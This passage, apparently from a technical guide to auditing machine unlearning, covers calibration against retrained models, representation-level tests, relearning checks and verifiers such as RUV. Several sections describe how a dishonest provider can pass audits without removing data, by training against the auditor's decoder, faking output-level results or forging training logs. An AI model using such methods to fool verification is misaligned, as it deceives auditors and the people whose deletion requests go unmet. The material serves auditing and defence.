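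A small excess is not enough for a pass. Suppose the excess had been 0.02. With ten retrained models, the 95% limits would run from −0.05 to 0.09, so the test could not distinguish a clean removal from one that left an excess of 0.09. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalence test for such cases. The researcher sets a margin in advance and calls two results equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

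Habbati and colleagues applied this standard to two versions of SalUn, one that updates the weights most important for the forgotten class and one that updates random weights. The margin was a difference of five percentage points in how often a simple classifier recovered the class. On CIFAR-10, the versions differed by 0.6 points and met the standard. On CIFAR-100, they differed by 1.2 points but did not meet it, because the results varied too much from class to class. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. An auditor should likewise pass a model only when the confidence limits lie inside the margin, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.

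### A reference range from ten retrained models

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, calibrated a test with ten retrained models. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and measured the CKA between each unlearned model's features and the retrained models' features on the forget set. To decide whether a score was unusual, they did the following:

1. Compute the CKA between retrained models, which gives 45 pairs.
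2. Draw a random sample of the retrained models, with repeats allowed, and form a reference range from its pairs.
3. Check whether the model under test falls outside that range.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often it falls outside.

A rate of 95% or more counts as "detected", 5% or less as "no signature", and anything between as "inconclusive". The same rule applies to five other measures, including whether unlearning shifts the average representation in the same direction as retraining does. An eleventh retrained model, kept out of the reference group, served as a check for false alarms.

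The table shows forget-set CKA and the accuracy of a linear probe on the forgotten class. SSD shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the forget set, Amnesiac is a form of relabelling, and POUR-P projects the last representation to remove the class.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Forget-set CKA | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 0.58 | 98.2 |
| Retrained, held out | 0 | 0.80 | 45.1 |
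| SCRUB | 0 | 0.52 | 46.0 |
| SSD | 0 | 0.60 | 70.2 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 0.09 | 74.7 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 0.63 | 83.4 |

The retrained models' CKA range was 0.78 to 0.84. All seven unlearning methods in the study fell outside this range in every resample, while the held-out retrained model fell outside it in only 0.09% of resamples. All seven methods therefore clearly fail if the claim is that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one.

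A low CKA with the retrained models is much weaker evidence that the class survived, because it can also mean that unlearning rearranged or damaged the features. SCRUB's features are further from the retrained models' features than the original model's are, yet a probe reads the forgotten class from them about as well as from a retrained model's. Of the four unlearned models in the table, POUR-P has both the highest CKA and the highest probe accuracy. An auditor who wants to know whether information remains should therefore calibrate a decoder's score in the same way.

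Yong and colleagues also warn against taking a result inside the range as proof of complete forgetting or privacy. The model has shown no sign of a problem on that measure, but a different decoder might still reveal one.

The range is still based on only ten models, even after resampling them 10,000 times. Even the held-out retrained model was inconclusive on one of the six measures, where it fell outside the range in 18% of resamples. An auditor who tries many measures and reports the worst result will eventually fail a properly retrained model. It is safer to choose one main measure in advance, or to require stronger evidence when using several.

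How the reference models were trained also matters. The main text describes them as trained from scratch, but the appendix says that the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. This is appropriate if the original model started from the same weights. Reference models that started from random weights would probably differ more from one another, which would widen the range.

### RULER, with and without a retrained model

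CKA summarises a whole set of inputs, so it is a poor fit for checking one person's deletion request. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) propose scores that start from single records. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as census and medical records, and used four unlearning methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, all four methods passed the output-level tests.

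Their score M₂ needs a retrained model. Let c(x) be the cosine similarity between record x's representations in the unlearned and retrained models. Then

M₂ = mean of c(x) over the forget set − median of c(x) over the retain set

A negative value means the two models match less closely on forgotten records than on retained ones. The original and retrained models must start from the same random weights for their coordinates to be comparable.

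M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in ten. The values were tiny, from −0.0008 to −0.0047. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median with a mean, five of the 12 values changed sign and only three remained significant. A few retained records with low similarity pull the mean below the median by about as much as the effect itself, so subtracting a median from a mean could give a negative result even if forgotten and retained records behaved alike.

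Cosma and Finke answer this concern with pairs of retrained models, for which M₂ was centred roughly on zero. But those pairs came from different random seeds, unlike the pairs in the main test. The main results also came from training on the full dataset at every step, and with ordinary small batches M₂ became positive for three of the four methods. For these reasons, I would not fail a model on M₂ alone.

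Their other score, M₄, needs no retrained model:

1. For each forgotten record, find the most similar retained record in the unlearned model's features and note the similarity.
2. Do the same for every retained record, excluding the record itself.
3. Compute the share of retained records whose similarity is no higher than the forgotten record's.

If forgotten records blend in with the rest, the average share should be about 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret a higher value as residual memory and a lower one as a sign that unlearning pushed the records too far away.

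However, 0.50 is not a safe pass mark. M₄ was about 0.60 on the breast cancer data, and within each dataset the retrained and unlearned models gave similar values, so the deviation evidently came from the data. An auditor can correct for this with little extra work by computing M₄ for unseen records from the same source and using that value instead of 0.50.

Cosma and Finke trained a ResNet-18 to predict gender from photographs of 158 people and used all the photographs of certain people as the forget set. Before unlearning, M₄ was 0.94 for the smallest forget set and 0.73 for the largest. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91, while SCRUB lowered it to 0.24 on the smallest set. They interpret the high values as a sign that the model had memorized identities. But the smallest set had only about 43 photographs of very few people, whose faces may just resemble many others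 in the data. M₂, which unlike M₄ uses a retrained model, was close to zero and varied a lot on the same task.

### How tightly the forgotten class clusters

Larger differences appear when the provider removes a whole class. Habbati and colleagues measured whether the forgotten class still forms a cluster, using the silhouette score. For one image, let a be its average distance to images of its own class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is

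(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the image is closer to another class than to its own. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class averaged 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 in retrained models, so SalUn left a compact cluster that retraining does not produce.

They also ran a nearest-average test like the one by Gao and colleagues, but computed the forgotten class's average from only five images. The table shows the percentage of the forgotten class that this test and a linear probe each recovered.

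| Test | SalUn | Retrained | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Nearest average, CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 22.4 |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 91.8 | – |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | 87.4 | – |

The untrained network helps explain the retrained model's scores. On CIFAR-10, recovery is 25.5% with random weights and 41.5% with the retrained model, so more than half of the retrained model's score requires no training. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's recovery is almost as low as the untrained network's.

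SalUn matches the retrained model exactly on the CIFAR-100 nearest-average test, but a linear probe still scores five points higher on SalUn than on the retrained model. The match seems to depend on which layers change. When Habbati and colleagues updated only the earlier layers, forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, but nearest-average recovery stayed at 59.0%, close to the original model's 67.9%. Changes in the late layers can therefore make the class look as scattered as it does after retraining, even when a linear probe can still separate it, so an auditor should not base a pass on a clustering score alone.

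The comparison is flawed in both tests because the original models trained for 182 passes through the data and the retrained ones for only 40. Part of the five-point difference under the probe could come from the shorter training. The difference of more than 50 points on CIFAR-10 is much harder to explain that way.

### Relearning as a cross-check

A relearning test doesn't depend on a decoder, so it can catch knowledge that an inversion missed. The difficulty is that fine-tuning also teaches.

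Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, then fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten data. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table shows the results at three learning rates, which set the size of each unlearning step.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, relearned (%) | Retain set, unlearned (%) | Retain set, relearned (%) |
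|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Xu and colleagues call the collapse reversible at the two lower rates and irreversible at the highest. Accuracy after unlearning would not have shown how different these outcomes are, but the distance between the original and unlearned models' representations did. It was about 12 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest.

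The fine-tuning used the forgotten texts themselves, so the forget-set figures don't prove that those texts survived unlearning. Several models ended up more accurate on them than the original model, one reaching 83.8%, so the fine-tuning probably taught them something. Xu and colleagues had no retrained model to show how fast a model that had never seen the texts would learn them. The retain-set figures are better evidence. Retain accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the fine-tuning data came from the forget set, so that ability must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

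An auditor can apply the same logic to forgotten material by fine-tuning on one part of the forget set and testing on another. The two parts must not share facts. For example, if the training part includes questions about an author, the test questions should all be about other authors.

The choice of relearning data can also change whether a model passes. Xu and colleagues tested a method that updates only selected, influential weights. Fine-tuning on retained data raised forget accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%, and in a second setting unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this forgetting seemingly irreversible. In their main experiments, which used other methods, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

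Yong and colleagues included retrained models. They fine-tuned each network on five images of the forgotten class until it recognised at least 90% of that class's test images.

| Model | Runs that got there | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D, a variant of POUR-P | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
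| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D regained the class sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their other abilities, which suggests that they had not fully lost it. SCRUB was fastest, but by then it got every image of the other classes wrong. A network can score 100% on a class by giving every image that label, so SCRUB's speed is little evidence that it still remembered the class.

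*Source-Free Class Relearning* describes a version that uses no real images, so it cannot teach the model what the class looks like. The auditor generates random vectors in place of last-layer representations and runs them through the head. The auditor keeps the head's label for vectors confidently assigned to a retained class and gives the forgotten class's label to those with the least confident predictions, assuming that they lie near the boundaries where the class used to be. The auditor then trains only the head on both groups.

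The score combines two quantities. F is the rise in forget accuracy, and R is 1 minus any fall in retain accuracy:

RS = 2RF / (R + F)

If forget accuracy rises from 0 to 54% and retain accuracy falls by three points, RS is 2 × 0.97 × 0.54 / 1.51 = 0.69. A retrained model reached that score for one CIFAR-10 class it had never seen. Averaged over the ten classes, retrained models classified 32.7% of the missing class correctly after this procedure. SCRUB reached 33.2%, and Bad Teacher, which trains a model to imitate a random network on the forget set, reached 96.2%. Without the retrained models for comparison, SCRUB's 33.2% would have looked like a sign of incomplete unlearning.

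The paper therefore subtracts the retrained model's RS from the unlearned model's RS for each class and reports the largest difference, which is 0.12 for SCRUB and 0.77 for Bad Teacher. The largest of ten differences will usually be above zero even when their average is not, so 0.12 is not a reason to fail SCRUB, but Bad Teacher's 0.77 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

### When relearning and inversion disagree

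The network unlearned with Amnesiac did not relearn the class in any of the three runs, but a probe could identify the class from its features with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for a retrained model. The failure to relearn does not invalidate the probe result. Five images and a fixed number of passes may be too little to repair a network that relabelling has disrupted, and the information the probe found is still there even if the repair fails. The auditor should report that the class can still be read from the features, but that this particular fine-tuning did not make the network relearn it.

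If an unlearned model relearns faster than retrained models but inversion finds no excess, the knowledge may be in a layer that the auditor did not test, or in a form that the decoder cannot read. Testing other layers and using a different kind of decoder would help to find out. The unlearned model may also be faster at learning anything. To check, the auditor can teach the unlearned and retrained models something that none of them has seen, such as a new class of similar difficulty. If the unlearned model is equally far ahead on the new material, its faster relearning is not evidence that it kept the old knowledge.

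If both tests find that something remains, the evidence is strong because the tests make different errors. A null result from both is only as reliable as the controls, so the auditor should state the smallest excess each test could have detected.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

M₂ requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, so Cosma and Finke recommend it for occasional audits but not for individual requests or very large models. Xu and colleagues also consider retraining a large language model too expensive. There are three partial substitutes, and each supports a narrower claim.

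Invented data can replace retrained models altogether if someone plans ahead. Suppose an auditor writes 200 invented patient letters before training, and a coin toss decides which 100 the developer trains on. The developer later deletes those 100. If the decoder then averages 0.52 on them and 0.43 on the letters that stayed out, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between letters, the standard error of the difference is

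0.10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.014

The difference of 0.09 is more than six times that. These numbers are invented too, but the reasoning applies generally. Because the letters used for training were chosen at random, the excluded letters show how the deleted ones would have scored if the model had never seen them.

The result applies to invented letters like these, but real records may have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, which makes them harder to remove. A provider who can recognise the invented letters could also treat them differently. If the model already exists, the auditor can fine-tune a copy on invented facts, as TOFU does, and apply the provider's method to it. This tests the method on recently learned facts, which may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in the pretraining data.

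Small replicas are useful for choosing a decoder and checking that the audit can detect a known failure. The developer trains them with and without the forget set, and the auditor runs the whole protocol on them. A pass mark set on small replicas may not carry over to a larger model. On CIFAR-100, Yong and colleagues found that SCRUB cut accuracy on the forget set to 0.4% with ResNet-18 but only to 67.8% with the larger ResNet-50. Replicas of several sizes would at least show whether the scores change steadily with scale.

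For hazardous knowledge, the closest substitute is a model whose developer filtered the relevant documents out of its pretraining data. The filter has to catch paraphrases and near-copies, because deleting exact copies was not enough in the experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. If the filtered model learned the material from documents the filter missed, the pass mark will be too low, and failed unlearning could look like a success.

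A filtered model may also differ from the audited one in size, training data or general ability. The double subtraction from the worked example reduces this problem. The auditor scores both models on hazardous questions and on ordinary biology questions of similar difficulty, then compares the gap between the two scores in each model. With only one filtered model, the auditor can't estimate the spread, so an excess of 0.17 could be six times the normal variation or well within it. The auditor can use the spread from small replicas instead, but should say so in the verdict.

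## Passing the test without forgetting, and erasing too much

Even a well-calibrated test can mislead if the provider has tuned the model to pass it, erased more than retraining would, or never unlearned anything.

### Training against the decoder

A provider that knows which decoder the auditor will use can add that decoder's success to the unlearning loss as a penalty. Gradient descent will then reduce the penalty through whatever change in the weights is easiest, which may not remove the information.

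In the earlier cat example, a photo had the representation (3, 1). Suppose the decoder reads the cat signal from the first coordinate. If the unlearned model swaps the coordinates, the representation becomes (1, 3) and the decoder reads 1 instead of 3. A new decoder trained on the swapped representations would learn to read the 3 from the second coordinate.

The auditor should therefore train a new decoder on each submitted model. A provider can respond by retraining its own copy of the decoder throughout unlearning. That rules out simple rearrangements, but the result still applies only to decoders of that kind. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about concept erasure, where a guarantee may hold only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers. Patil and colleagues' defence against the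 logit lens had this weakness, blocking the lens attacks but not reworded questions. A penalty on the last layer also puts little pressure on earlier layers to change.

It helps to keep some decoders, layers and test records secret until the provider has submitted the model. The secret decoders should differ in kind from those the provider could have used. If the provider trained against a linear probe, a second linear probe with another random seed adds little, while a nearest-average classifier or a pixel search can fail in different ways from a linear probe. Once the auditor publishes the details, the next provider can train against the secret decoders too.

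Stronger decoders help only if they are also run on retrained models for comparison. Suppose a linear probe recovers 12% of the forgotten facts from the unlearned model and 11% from retrained ones, while a small neural network recovers 45% and 15%. Then the unlearned model has probably kept the facts in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. If the network had recovered 45% from both, its higher score would come from making better use of general features.

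### One-point contraction

Jung and colleagues try to leave nothing for any decoder to find. Their method, one-point contraction (OPC), pushes the features of all forgotten examples towards a single point, the origin. If the forgotten photos all had exactly the same representation, no decoder could tell them apart. The method minimises

average of CE(m(x), y) over the retain set + average of ‖m(x)‖ over the forget set

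where m(x) is the list of class scores for image x, CE is the ordinary classification loss and ‖m(x)‖ is the length of the list, treated as a vector.

Short score vectors provably force the model to be unsure. The theorem gives a minimum for the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, and this minimum rises to the highest possible entropy as the scores shrink to zero. With ten classes and a score vector of length 1, no class can receive more than about 24% of the probability. At length 10, one class can receive more than 99.9%.

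This theorem is about outputs, so it does not show that the features hold no information. The head of a ResNet-18 turns 512 features into ten scores, and many different feature vectors give scores of zero and therefore the same loss. The 2026 revision itself describes a model with near-uniform predictions and intact feature clusters as an example of shallow forgetting.

The evidence that the features collapsed is experimental. On forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, the earlier CKA scores showed that the OPC model's features resemble the original's far less than a retrained model's do. CKA ignores overall scale, so OPC must have changed the arrangement of these features, not just shrunk them. On retained images the similarity was 0.89, higher than the retrained model's 0.78, so the low score on forgotten classes doesn't come from general damage. A newly fitted head and the linear map described earlier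 also recovered little.

After OPC removed three CIFAR-10 classes, the model still classified 93.1% of test images from the other classes correctly, compared with 91.7% for the retrained model. OPC took about 17 minutes, while retraining took 59 and the other methods took at most 11 each.

The revision also applies OPC to a small image generator to remove the class "airplane". Afterwards, a classifier detected no aeroplane in 99.98% of the images generated for that class, almost the same rate as after retraining. But OPC did this by pushing the generator's embedding of the class towards zero. As with the erasure methods that target a concept's name, an auditor would still have to check whether another input can make the generator produce aeroplanes again.

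### Forgetting more than retraining does

Jung and colleagues defend OPC on the grounds that its goal is stricter than matching a retrained model. They want the features to contain no information about the forget set, because an attacker could exploit whatever remains. They also object that conventional unlearning often fails to make a model malfunction on deleted data, especially when the deleted records are a random sample. They therefore allow forget accuracy to fall below the retrained model's, as long as performance on other data does not suffer.

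The table shows the consequences when they deleted a random tenth of the training images. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | SVHN, deleted images | SVHN, unseen images | CIFAR-10, deleted images | CIFAR-10, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 92.7 | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| Retrained | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| OPC | 7.5 | 92.6 | 84.2 | 90.9 |

The retrained models treat deleted images like any other images they have never seen. The OPC model for SVHN, however, misclassifies 92.5% of the deleted images and only 7.4% of the unseen ones. Anyone who has a photograph and its correct label could therefore guess that it was deleted if the model misclassifies it. This would identify most of the deleted photographs while wrongly flagging few of the unseen ones, and so expose the deletion requests of people who wanted privacy.

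Jung and colleagues measured privacy risk with membership inference and got scores of 0.607 for OPC and 0.583 for retraining. They don't consider the difference significant, so the score evidently misses most of this signal. The signal is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where OPC gets 15.8% of the deleted images wrong and 9.1% of the unseen ones.

Other methods also erase too much, and the usual way of reading results can hide it. In the study by Yong and colleagues, the membership inference score on the forgotten class was 26.3% for a retrained model, 4.9% for SSD and 4.2% for Amnesiac. Their table marks lower scores as better, but a score far below the retrained model's also departs from what retraining produces. FG-OrIU's reconstructions, which were probably worse than a blank image, may be another case of over-erasure. UNSIR, which Yong and colleagues also tested, left almost no similarity to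 the retrained models' features on the forgotten class, but it also cut accuracy on the other classes to 27.6%. A decoder would probably fail on that model because of this general damage.

Triantafillou and colleagues offer a way to decide how much forgetting is enough. They distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. Untraining is judged against a model trained without those examples, and unlearning against a model trained without any example of the concept, including examples outside the forget set.

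For untraining, the amount to remove depends on how strongly the model memorised an example. They use this score:

memorisation = P(correct if trained with the example) − P(correct if trained without it)

If the score is zero, leaving the model unchanged may be the right response to a deletion request. On SVHN, training on the deleted images raised accuracy on them by only about six percentage points, from 92.9% to 99.2%. OPC lowered that accuracy by 92 points, so most of what it removed was the general ability to read house numbers, which the model could also have learned from other people's photographs.

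Even for a whole concept, Triantafillou and colleagues use a model that never learned it as the standard. Such a model can still have features that partly separate the missing class. OPC aims to leave less information than either reference contains.

That can be reasonable for hazardous knowledge. A model that could work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary biology would be dangerous even if a retrained model could do the same, and a gap between the unlearned and retrained models would not expose a patient's deletion request. Triantafillou and colleagues also acknowledge that some general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, have no natural set of training examples to leave out. Retraining provides no clear reference for removing those capabilities.

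Retraining is the better standard for personal records, but Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, imitating perfect retraining can let an attacker reconstruct records that were never deleted. An auditor of a deletion request should at least use a two-sided test, which flags a score well below the range of retrained models as well as one above it.

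### Checking a provider who may be lying

A dishonest provider can make the outputs look right without trying to unlearn, leaving the representations unchanged. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built submissions that do this and tested them on three verifiers that check only outputs. The verifiers accepted 97.0% of them when the request was to remove a class and 97.7% when it was to remove individual records. Producing one submission took less than ten seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for retraining.

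The result is a problem for proposals that rely on outputs because outputs are easy to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), for example, describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and replaces the comparison with a statistical independence test on outputs. This avoids retraining, but the provider still controls the evidence.

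Zhou and colleagues propose Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which compares the internal states of the original and unlearned models. The verifier needs both models, the forget set, and some retained and reference examples. It runs the models in software that exposes their representations, and does not need weights, gradients or training logs. For each example, it measures how much unlearning changed:

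- which units of the representation are active
- the direction of the representation
- which ten reference examples are its nearest neighbours
- how well it fits among reference examples of a compatible class, as a rank

RUV uses the last representation before the head when verifying that a class was unlearned, but averages over the earlier blocks of the network for individual records. In a test on CIFAR-10, using only the last representation for individual records lowered RUV's accuracy from 95.7% to 74.2%.

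Any further training moves representations a little, so RUV subtracts the average change in an equal number of retained examples. When the request concerns individual records, these controls come from the same classes as those records. RUV then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. It accepts the provider's claim if the second-largest of the four standardised differences exceeds about 95% of the values from the shuffles, so one unusual measurement is not enough.

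Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of celebrity faces, using retraining, SISA and four approximate unlearning methods. RUV accepted 98.9% of class removals and 94.9% of removals of individual records, and rejected over 99% of the deceptive submissions. The four differences averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 standard deviations after retraining without a class, and were all close to zero for the deceptive submissions.

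RUV also rejected at least 92.9% of submissions in which the provider changed the model without unlearning the requested data, whether the provider had only continued training, removed different records, or fine-tuned on the forget set with the correct labels. It was worse at detecting incomplete unlearning. When the provider removed only three quarters of the examples in the requested class, RUV still accepted the claim 84% of the time.

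### A change is not a removal

For the 98.9% figure, Zhou and colleagues count RUV as correct whenever it accepts a model on which someone ran an unlearning method as configured. They do not check whether the method removed the information. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RUV accepted 98.6% of class removals with Amnesiac and 98.4% with SSD, but those models still classified 11.0% and 12.8% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 1.5% after retraining. Using the same dataset and architecture, Yong and colleagues found that a linear probe read the forgotten class from both methods' features far better than from a retrained model's. RUV therefore accurately detects that a provider did something specific to the forget set, but this does not show that the model forgot it.

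A model can pass RUV's test and still keep the information it was meant to forget. Suppose unlearning rotates the representations of cats by 90 degrees and leaves all other animals alone, so that a cat at (3, 1) moves to (−1, 3). One of the cat's two units is no longer active, and the direction of its representation has changed completely, while the retained animals have not moved. Two of RUV's four measures respond strongly, which is enough to pass. But a decoder that rotates the cats back recovers every one exactly, as long as no other animal occupies their new positions.

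The fine-tuning control does not rule this out. RUV usually rejected further training on correctly labelled cats, which preserves information about them, but this is only one of many changes that do so. The linear map that Jung and colleagues fitted suggests largely reversible changes are common among real unlearning methods.

Zhou and colleagues prove that RUV accepts a model with probability at most 5% if the forgotten and retained examples respond alike. This protects against providers who leave the representations untouched. They also argue that faking an internal change would take at least as much work as unlearning, because the provider would first need an unlearned model to imitate. But RUV does not require the submitted model to resemble an unlearned one. Unlike RULER's M₂ score, it does not compare the model with a retrained one, so it cannot measure whether the change was the right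 one.

RUV also relies on the software to report the submitted model's representations faithfully, and it can't detect whether the provider later deploys a different model. Within these limits, it is a good first check. On a ResNet-18 it takes about four seconds and should catch a provider who has left the features unchanged. A model that passes still needs an inversion test with retrained controls.

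### What final weights cannot prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights. An auditor with every weight of the final model therefore still could not prove how the provider had trained it.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves it towards the average of two numbers. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, and so is the average of 3 and 5, so both pairs cause the same step. If the 6 belongs to Anna, the provider can keep the model unchanged and claim to have trained it on 3 and 5.

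A training log does not prove whether a model was trained on a particular record. The log lists the data used at each step and the weights before and after it, so a verifier can repeat the steps and check whether the weights match. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and searched for batches without a chosen record that would reproduce the logged steps. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by only about 0.000001. Larger batches made a match easier to find because their averages vary less.

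They conclude that the only claim a provider can support is that it used a particular algorithm, and only if outsiders can inspect that algorithm. They also call definitions based on the final weights self-contradictory, since the same model could count as both trained and not trained on a record. That objection is weaker against the definition of exact unlearning used here, which compares probabilities under ordinary random training, because a batch chosen to imitate Anna's record is not an ordinary random batch. But the auditor sees one set of weights and cannot tell from it how the provider chose the batches.

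Inversion can still refute a claim about the outcome. If inverting the weights recovers a scar from Anna's photograph, and inverting retrained models never does, the scar is evidence against the claim even if the training log looks plausible. But inversion cannot confirm that the provider carried out the request, since retraining without a record may leave the weights unchanged, as it did for record C in the earlier linear classifier.

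*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest provider can mislead a verifier even with an accurate training log. The provider retrains without the deleted records, but chooses retained examples that change the model in a similar way to the deleted ones. A verifier can repeat every step exactly and find no deleted record in any of them. The same approach can also get past tests in which data owners plant specially marked examples, ask for their deletion and check whether the model still responds to the marks.

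Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting model still fits the full dataset, including the deleted records, reasonably well. It may still lack what was unique to each record. If the chosen examples share the pose in Anna's photograph but not her scar, an inversion should not be able to recover the scar from this model. The provider has broken its promise to retrain normally, but may have harmed Anna less than the word "dishonest" suggests.

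Stronger proofs of the training process link the log to the computation that was run. Zhang and colleagues describe one system that uses trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor that the provider cannot tamper with, and another that uses cryptographic proofs. Both can remove the tolerance for small errors that Thudi and colleagues exploited. An auditor can then verify which program ran and which data it used, which they could not do from the outputs or the final weights.

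The provider could still pass such a check with carefully chosen batches, because it really did train on them. To prevent this, the verified program would also have to control how the data is selected, for example by using a random seed that the provider cannot choose. If the provider used an approximate method such as SalUn, a proof that it ran the method as described would not show that the method removes the class, so the auditor would still have to test the features.
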